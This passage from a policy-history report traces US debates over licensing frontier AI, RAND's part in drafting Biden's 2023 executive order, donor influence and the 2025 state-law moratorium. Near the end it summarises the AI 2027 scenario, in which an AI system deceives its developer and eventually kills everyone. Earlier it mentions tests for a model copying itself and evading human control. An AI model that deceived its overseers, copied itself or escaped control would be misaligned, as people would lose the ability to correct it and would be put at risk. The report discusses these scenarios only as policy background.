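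Drug and aviation regulators also have large specialist staffs. The Stanford group argued that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and that the government would struggle to ensure that private auditors were independent. They advised against creating an AI "super-agency" and preferred to start with reports of harmful incidents and government oversight of outside audits.

Supporters of licensing agreed that expertise was scarce. Gregory Smith suggested building on the Commerce Department's work on AI testing or the Energy Department's national laboratories, or creating a new agency. He thought the regulator's speed might matter most. Anderljung and colleagues feared that regulators who knew less than the companies would end up serving them. Their remedies included making officials wait before taking industry jobs and rotating staff between posts.

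Long experience does not remove this danger. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But the government knows more about frontier models than it did in 2023, because CAISI now tests them. It has had less practice refusing permission to a company that disagrees with the test results, which a licensing body would have to do.

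### The Gladstone plan and the Romney framework

In January 2024 Gregory Smith divided the work of making a frontier model into three stages: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example of how licensing might work, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. The licence at each stage could include security requirements, to stop a rival government from stealing the model before the deployment rules applied.

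Gladstone AI, a four-person company that trained officials in AI, proposed a more drastic plan. The State Department had hired it in November 2022, under a $250,000 contract, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Its staff spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and company employees before publishing the action plan in March 2024.

Gladstone recommended a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development and deployment. Above one compute threshold, companies would need permission to train and release a model. Above a higher threshold, Congress would ban training. The regulator would set both thresholds, but Gladstone suggested the ban might start just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put both models below 10^26 operations, so the ban could have begun at roughly the level where Biden's order only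 required a report.

Gladstone also wanted the government to consider urgently whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. It recommended tightening controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips, and cooperating with allies to control the supply chain.

Gladstone's plan shows the problem with treating compute as a measure of danger. Anderljung and colleagues used a threshold to select models for testing, and a developer could still release a model that passed. Gladstone's ban would have applied regardless of test results. Developers later trained models with far more compute than GPT-4, all of which would have been illegal if the regulator had set that limit and left it unchanged.

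Newspapers covered the plan because the State Department had paid for it, but it carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. Congress has not created the regulator or banned training above any threshold. BIS tightened chip controls again, but it had been doing so since 2022.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a more limited framework in April 2024. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, the framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from the largest and most advanced models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would report doing so and check their customers. Developers would notify the government before training a model and would protect the model from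 theft.

A developer would also need a licence before release, and the terms would depend on the model's risk. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to approved customers. The senators considered giving the job to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency, and asked for comments by 17 May.

This version answered some of the earlier objections. The senators limited the review to four risks, so regulators would not have to decide whether a model was safe in general, and they accommodated open models. Their framework still relied on compute to choose the models and on reliable tests for the four risks. Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned it into the December 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office, with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The bill expired and Romney retired from the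 Senate when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### Grades for the licensing proposals

Altman probably influenced the licensing provision in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Few people in Washington were proposing licences for general-purpose models in May 2023, when he suggested them in person to the subcommittee the two senators led, and both adopted the idea within four months. There is little evidence that he influenced more than the general idea. Several senators already wanted an AI agency, Matheny had also called for licensing, and the provisions on facial recognition and state enforcement did not come from Altman.

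*Frontier AI Regulation* has not been shown to have influenced the framework. It appeared after Hawley had endorsed licensing, and the senators left out its most distinctive conditions. The evidence is stronger that the paper influenced Biden's executive order, which contains the same 10^26 figure and describes the evasion of human control in almost the same words, although the drafters may have taken that language from another source. Microsoft's influence on the framework has not been shown either, since the only evidence is a shared phrase and the company's approval.

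Gregory Smith's article is the closest match to the Romney framework, but it has not been shown to have influenced it. Three months after the article, the senators organised their proposal around the same three stages and considered the same departments to carry it out. However, these are natural ways to divide the subject, and Smith had no known contact with the senators' offices. Gladstone's influence has not been shown either. Its plan came out only five weeks before the framework, and its most unusual recommendation, the ban on training, has little in common with the senators' proposal.

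## What did RAND and its funders contribute to the 2023 executive order on AI?

On 30 October 2023, while senators were working on plans for licences, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government but not to ask its permission. RAND helped the White House draft it. Critics in Congress and the press later asked whether RAND had been serving its donors, one of whom had invested in an AI company.

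### What section 4 required

The order's rules for frontier models are in section 4. Congress had passed no law on such models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The Biden administration told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to:

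- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and look for dangerous behaviour

The test results were to cover biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself, among other subjects. But until the government published its guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run.

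These duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold could cover specialised biology models, which take far less computing to train. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, also had to report its location and capacity. A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster a tenth of that size, and would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

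Biden used separate emergency economic powers for cloud computing. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities, though American customers would face no such checks.

Section 4 also covered synthetic DNA, which someone could order from a supplier to build a pathogen. It gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders and customers. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but agencies that fund life sciences would require their grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it.

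### How RAND took part

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a 2024 committee letter. According to his summary, RAND's senior information scientist (a title held by Jeff Alstott) and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* also describes the Politico article as treating RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements.

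RAND acknowledged taking part but described a smaller role. According to Cruz, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had said that RAND assisted with the drafting, and a spokesperson then described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These accounts could all be true, since staff can send draft text to the White House without involving Matheny and call it a recommendation. They differ mainly over how much RAND supplied. Outsiders can't tell which sentences came from RAND without seeing the drafts.

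Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He alleged that RAND had played an "outsized role" and that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He also claimed that RAND had ties to companies that would benefit from the order, and that it had helped the administration censor social media. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and name everyone there who had advised the government on the order.

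Some of the letter is wrong or exaggerated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy, a RAND funder, the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was a separate foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Section 4, which Cruz described as a plan to control speech, ordered work on labelling and detecting AI-generated content but gave officials no power to remove what people posted. His claim about the six recommendations is easier to check, because both texts are public.

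### Six recommendations and the order

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. The hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (U.S. Senate, 2023), lists two other witnesses, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott argued that the government needed to oversee three stages of AI development: hardware, training and release.

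He told the senators that existing models could already help terrorists plan and carry out a biological attack that would cause a pandemic. His written statement cited no experiment to support this, and two months earlier Anderljung and colleagues had written that they did not think any existing general-purpose model was that dangerous. A RAND team, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, later tested the idea in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot's help and those written with the internet alone.

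| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match | Was it distinctive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s; checks apply only to foreign cloud customers; no security standard | Partial | Reporting clusters was; customer checks were not |
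| Require security against theft for models above 10^26 operations | Developers of such models report whatever security they have | Partial | The figure was; the call for security was not |
| Have independent assessors review models before and during training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests | Weak | No |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | No safe harbour | None | The legal protection was, to a degree; sharing was not |
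| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that produce it, check their customers | A voluntary framework includes customer screening | Partial | No |
| Screen synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen; the order sets no length | Partial | No |

Cruz was therefore right about most of the subjects but not about what the order did with them. The order has no safe harbour, and the closest provision in section 4 is an advisory board on security and incident response. Alstott proposed independent assessments, but the order required companies to report their own tests. In the remaining four cases, the order addressed his subject but required less of companies than he had proposed.

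The difference in strength does not show that the White House rejected Alstott's advice. He was speaking to senators, who can create new legal duties, while the order's drafters had to use powers Congress had already granted. In his testimony, he did not mention the Defense Production Act (which made the reporting rules possible), the lower threshold for biological models, or labels for AI-generated content.

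Most of what the two texts share had already appeared elsewhere. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. Microsoft had proposed in May that cloud companies should verify their customers. The provisions on foreign cloud customers built on an order Trump issued in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. For DNA screening, Biden told officials to draw on existing government guidance.

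That leaves the reporting of computing clusters and the threshold of 10^26 operations. Few others had proposed a national register of large clusters, although Microsoft had suggested licensing data centres. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than anyone had used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues had offered the same figure as an option in July, so Alstott was not the only possible source.

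The testimony may have had little effect on the order. If RAND staff were sending drafts to the White House, officials would have known their views before the hearing. Alstott may also have been recommending plans that began inside the government, since he had worked on technology risks at the White House science office and the National Security Council before he joined RAND.

Alstott had been promoting some of them for months. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, describes an email he sent on 19 April to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and told them it was not a RAND report. A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday,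 confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished.

The email is also relevant to the Senate's licensing plans. Altman suggested a licensing agency to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 16 May, nearly four weeks after Alstott claimed to have reached 40 staff members. If any of those staff members worked for the two senators, Altman deserves less credit for their framework than the public record suggests.

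Alstott's testimony had a more visible effect on Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard it. Romney said Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later he published a framework with the same three stages of oversight. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, joined him in sponsoring the bill that followed. The testimony is therefore a documented way RAND could have influenced the framework, though by then the order had made both the 10^26 threshold and the idea of customer checks familiar.

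### What the order left out, and what survived

Section 4 did not allow the government to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The order has no equivalent of Alstott's proposal to hold back unsafe models, which would have come close to a licence. The order also did not restrict the publication of model weights, although Alstott had warned that a model's spread essentially can't be stopped once its developer puts it online. Biden instead asked for a public consultation on the subject.

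In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 within his first week in office. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) by BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, describes the change as a move away from Biden's focus on oversight.

Other parts of Biden's AI policy lasted longer, including the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration kept and renamed CAISI. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI and $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes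 abroad.

Support for DNA screening also continued under Trump. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. This proposal is close to both Biden's rule and Alstott's last two recommendations.

### Who paid for RAND's work

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many in the movement think advanced AI could threaten human survival, and the foundation has paid for much of the policy research on that danger.

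Accounts of its gifts to RAND in 2023 differ. RAND's critics have cited both $15 million and $16 million, and the figures look like two estimates of the same sum, but they cover different gifts:

- Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million, which the foundation gave in April 2023 for a training programme and a research fund.
- Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million from October 2023, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI.
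- Politico reported $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023. Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift to RAND of $14 million, which may be the same one.

Cruz's $16 million adds the April and October gifts. Politico's "more than $15 million" adds the April gift and the one for biosecurity. The three gifts total $26 million, or $30 million if the foundation's figure for biosecurity refers to the May gift. The October gift arrived in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting.

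Matheny could decide how to spend each gift. The foundation continued to support RAND after the order, with $2.5 million in 2024 and another $2.5 million in May 2025. It also gave $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed.

Critics worried about the donors' financial interests as well as their beliefs. Moskovitz helped fund Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on the company's board, and in September 2023 Matheny joined a five-member trust that oversees it. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

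It is doubtful whether the order helped Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared the worry that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, disputed this. But Biden's order did not require licences. A start-up that trained models below the reporting threshold had nothing to report, while Anthropic could expect to cross it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had also publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners".

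### Fellows in Congress and borrowed staff

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside the government. In 2022 it provided nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets outside organisations pay the salaries of staff on loan to the government.

By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows held posts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State had current or former fellows, as did the offices of the three senators leading work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee had also hosted a fellow and later hired them full-time, though an aide said the fellow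 had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws or advise members on subjects their funders have an interest in. An Open Philanthropy page had listed drafting legislation among the fellows' expected tasks. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the money came from.

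Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or choose which offices fellows joined. He and Levine denied that their organisations screened candidates for beliefs about AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, but insisted that the senator made his own decisions.

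Congress lacks technical staff, so legislators who want advice on AI often have to get it from people paid by outside organisations. Other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellows. Zwetsloot said he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own to make programmes like his unnecessary.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported on records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97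 million between 2019 and 2021.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that nobody but Biden and his senior aides had directed his work. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. It acknowledged that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean donors were dictating their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

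The records show how Buchanan got his job but contain little about the order. The newspaper's main example of his work is restricting chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. CSET had been recommending chip controls since December 2019, before Anthropic existed. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's time, so taxpayers paid for it.

### Company money

Companies had more direct ways to influence the order, and a larger financial stake in it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how companies might shape regulation to serve their own interests. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and ten mentioned their influence on academic research. The experts mainly worried that this would lead to weak regulation or none. Cruz feared the opposite, rules so heavy that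 they would protect the leading companies. The study reports expert opinion and does not measure influence on any particular law.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on regulation and technology companies, explains that officials turn to industry for advice because AI changes quickly and they recognise that companies know far more about it than they do. These companies have their own interests. A think tank such as RAND can advise officials instead, but it is less independent if its donor has invested in one of the companies.

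*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors, and have more often taken advantage of existing rules. Altman's request for licences is a conspicuous exception.

AI companies had at least as clear an opportunity to influence section 4 as RAND did. The White House negotiated with them over testing and the security of model weights for the July 2023 promises, and three months later it required developers to report on both. These ideas were common by then, so the overlap does not show that the companies wrote the provisions. But a donor's gift to RAND is weaker evidence of influence than direct talks with the White House, and critics of the order who investigated only the gift missed the companies' larger commercial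 interest.

### Topics, conclusions and people

Critics of RAND's funding tend to combine the claims that the donor chose what RAND studied, what RAND concluded, and who did the work. Some evidence supports the claim about topics. Open Philanthropy classed one of its gifts under biosecurity and another under advanced AI, and those are the subjects of Alstott's six recommendations. But Matheny decided how RAND would spend the money, and Alstott had worked on both subjects in government before joining RAND. The money probably allowed RAND to do more of this work than it otherwise would have.

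Some critics thought the effect on which topics got attention was harmful enough by itself. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write an earlier White House document on AI and civil rights, feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how people concerned about AI risk spread their ideas through career advice, online forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. An account of the research from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that these people work across industry, academia and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in debates about AI. The paper does not study rival communities in the same depth, so it can't show that this one was unusually closed or influential.

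The distraction that Raji feared is hard to find in the order itself. Biden listed eight principles, including workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. RAND reportedly contributed to section 4, and the order still covered these other concerns.

There is no good evidence that Open Philanthropy chose RAND's conclusions. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Any research institute would say this, but the dates and results offer some support for it. Matheny testified to the Senate about AI in March 2023, a month before the first of that year's gifts. RAND's experiment on biological attacks weakened one of the main arguments for controlling AI models. Alstott was also promoting licences while Anthropic's co-founder was arguing against them, which would be odd if RAND had been working for Anthropic's investors.

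The case is strongest for the claim that funders had influence through the people they supported. Open Philanthropy said it gave RAND the April grant partly because it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work, and it let him decide how to spend the money. It also funded Horizon fellowships, which placed people in offices where they could help write laws. A donor can influence policy by choosing people whose views it already knows, without telling them what to conclude. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a donor choosing the best-qualified people. Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow drafted any part of the order.

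### How much of section 4 came from RAND?

RAND took part in drafting the order and has acknowledged making recommendations for some of its provisions. It probably influenced the rule on reporting large computing clusters, which few others had proposed, and the choice of 10^26 operations as a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had published that number first, but no one has shown that their paper reached or influenced the drafters.

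Nobody has shown that RAND influenced the provisions on testing, security, cloud customers or synthetic DNA. RAND may well have supplied text for them, but companies or the government had already proposed the same measures.

The evidence does not establish that Open Philanthropy influenced any provision of the order. Open Philanthropy's records show that it was paying for AI policy work at RAND six months before Biden signed the order, but they contain no instructions about what RAND should recommend.

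## Why did licensing lose support in 2024 and 2025?

In the summer of 2023, senators from both parties were discussing a federal agency to license AI developers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for one. Two years later, few people with the power to create such an agency still proposed it. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a plan for AI policy in which they asked for much more research money but no licences. That July, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In December, a House task force advised Congress to move in small steps and leave most regulation to the agencies that already oversaw each industry. By May 2025, Altman was warning senators against rules that would slow American AI down.

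Any of several developments might explain why licensing lost support in 2024 and 2025. Free-market institutes spent both years writing against regulation, rivalry with China came to dominate the discussion of AI in Washington, and researchers who looked for proof that chatbots made biological attacks easier did not find it. Trump's election in November 2024 might also explain the change, although licensing was already losing support before he won.

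### Thierer's learning period

In an essay published on 29 May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. Six days later, he attached the essay to his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024). Under his proposal, Congress would forbid any new general AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also override state and local laws that interfered with a national market, though states would keep some authority over education, insurance and policing. Existing laws would still apply to AI. Thierer did not say how long the moratorium should last.

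Thierer argues that a licensing body would have to decide what makes a model safe before anyone agrees on how to test for it. A wrong decision would affect every developer at once, and the harm would be hard to see, because nobody can identify the patient whom an unapproved diagnostic tool would have saved. Courts and existing agencies, by contrast, respond to harms that have already happened. His letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), lists the tools they already have, including laws on deceptive practices and civil rights, product recalls and lawsuits.

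Like critics in 2023, Thierer worried that compliance would cost small companies and open-source developers the most. A pause with an end date is easier to undo than an agency with a staff and a budget. The United States also has a precedent for restraint from the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration chose not to create an internet regulator. By 2022 the digital economy produced about 10 per cent of American GDP.

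This argument is persuasive for limited harms that can be traced to a company able to pay for them. It is much weaker for the harms that advocates of licensing had in mind, because a court cannot recall published model weights and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Thierer responded by disputing the danger itself, describing many proposals as resting on "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". If he was right, there was little reason to license anyone. But the history of the internet cannot settle that question, because nobody thought an early website could help build a weapon.

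A moratorium might also prevent some of the learning it was meant to allow, because Congress could see which rules worked if several states tried different ones. Thierer replied that a state such as California in effect regulates companies everywhere, so the other states cannot stay out of its experiment. AEI, a free-market think tank, argued instead that a moratorium would force Congress to write a proper law, since it could no longer point to the states as evidence that someone was dealing with AI. But a moratorium could just as easily reduce the pressure on Congress, because companies that no longer feared state laws would have less reason to ask for a federal one.

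The precedents Thierer cited suggest that such pauses are hard to end. In 2016, Congress made permanent a 1998 law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. A 2004 law that limited federal rules for private human spaceflight is now due to expire in 2028, after 24 years.

### From an essay to a 99–1 vote

By the end of March 2025, Thierer had counted more than 900 AI bills across the country, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Most state bills never pass, and only a few of these dealt with frontier models. He named New York, Illinois and Massachusetts as states with bills like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Still, in a letter of 3 April to Brett Guthrie, the House committee's chairman, Thierer said that a moratorium should at the very least cover state rules on frontier models. He quoted Guthrie as warning that America must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

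On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz asked witnesses at a hearing whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation of AI. Three days later, Guthrie's committee released the text of a moratorium as part of the budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. On 21 May Thierer warned a House subcommittee that American developers were caught between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect", in which Europe and California set the rules for everyone else (Thierer). The House passed the bill the next morning by one vote. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Thierer answered questions about the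 provision in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025).

Republicans had put the moratorium in the budget bill because the Senate can pass one without 60 votes. It began losing support almost as soon as it appeared (News From The States, 2025). Forty state attorneys general opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own powers. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against it, according to Tech Policy Press, which published a proposal for a narrower version. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium.

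The Senate approved the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 to 1 on 1 July and passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. The vote did not show support for licences either, since many of the senators who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or musicians' voices had never endorsed a federal licence for frontier models.

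Thierer probably influenced the moratorium. Few people were proposing a pause on AI laws when he did in 2024, he sent the idea to the relevant committee five weeks before it released its text, and Cruz used his phrase. Tech Policy Press credits him with suggesting the idea first. A news report reproduced in R Street Institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium* says only that the moratorium "echoed" his proposal. But OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted Congress to override state laws, and the House changed his plan considerably. Thierer had wanted to restrain the federal government as well as the states, but the House text left Congress free to create a licensing agency.

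The moratorium also cannot explain why federal licensing lost support, because Schumer's group had left licences out of its plan two weeks before Thierer published his essay. R Street had been arguing against AI regulation since early 2023, so its earlier work might have reached the senators, but there is no known record of any of them changing position because of it.

### Four documents about a race

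Thierer also argued that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States. Technology companies had been saying this for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

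The race seemed more urgent to people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extended recent trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He argued that millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research, making a decade of progress in a year or less. He expected the first country to reach that point to gain an overwhelming military advantage, so he wanted America to build huge data centres at home and stay ahead of China.

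Aschenbrenner had conditions, however. He wanted security fit for a military programme, because he thought AI companies protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. He also thought a long lead was valuable partly because the leader would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and make its systems safe. He had a financial interest in part of the argument, as soon after publishing he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its holdings at more than $1.5 billion. Ivanka Trump recommended the essays to her followers in September 2024, but she held no government post.

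In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations was that the US race to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". Congress would give AI and cloud companies multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give their orders its highest priority rating, so that suppliers filled them first. Neither measure concerned safety. The report also called for stronger enforcement of export controls. All 12 commissioners approved it.

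Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* checked the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending an American race. The commission also defined AGI inconsistently, as both equal to human ability and better than the best human at everything. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to reach AGI first, and compared the effort to the space programme.

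Nobody has shown that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner, who had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already old. Transformer cites a report that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball doubted that the atomic bomb was a useful model for AI. Congress has not funded the programme. In November 2025 Trump compared a new research effort, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but it was meant to use AI for science in the national laboratories.

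Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies and the military. They thought a rival would notice any American attempt to seize a decisive lead and sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They argued that the threat of sabotage could deter every country from a reckless attempt, and called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommended tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and making more chips in America.

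The last of the four, *AI 2027*, is a story about the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with four others and published in April 2025. In the story, an American company automates AI research in 2027, and Chinese spies steal the weights of one of its models. The company later discovers that a newer system has been deceiving it. In one ending, a committee decides to continue because China is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and replaces the system with one it can supervise.

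JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read any of the four papers. Kokotajlo discussed his forecasts with a New York Times columnist in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). A week later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), the vice president said that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might continue. The committee reasons the same way in the paper's ending where everyone dies. Vance did not dismiss a pause, but he accepted the paper's account of the race more readily than its warning about it.

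### How one premise supports opposite policies

The four documents share the belief that the United States must not fall behind China in AI. This belief alone does not determine whether a government should license developers. Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead. Chip controls that delay Chinese companies by six months would extend the lead to 18 months, while a licensing review that delays American companies by three months would cut it to nine. An official who cares only about the size of the lead will therefore support chip controls and oppose licences.

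A three-month review would still leave nine months of a 12-month lead over China, and whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the review is to catch something dangerous. A licence could also protect the lead if it made developers secure their model weights properly, because a successful theft could eliminate almost all of it. Gregory Smith of RAND had defended licensing partly on these grounds, but opponents who cited China usually considered the delay without the risk of theft.

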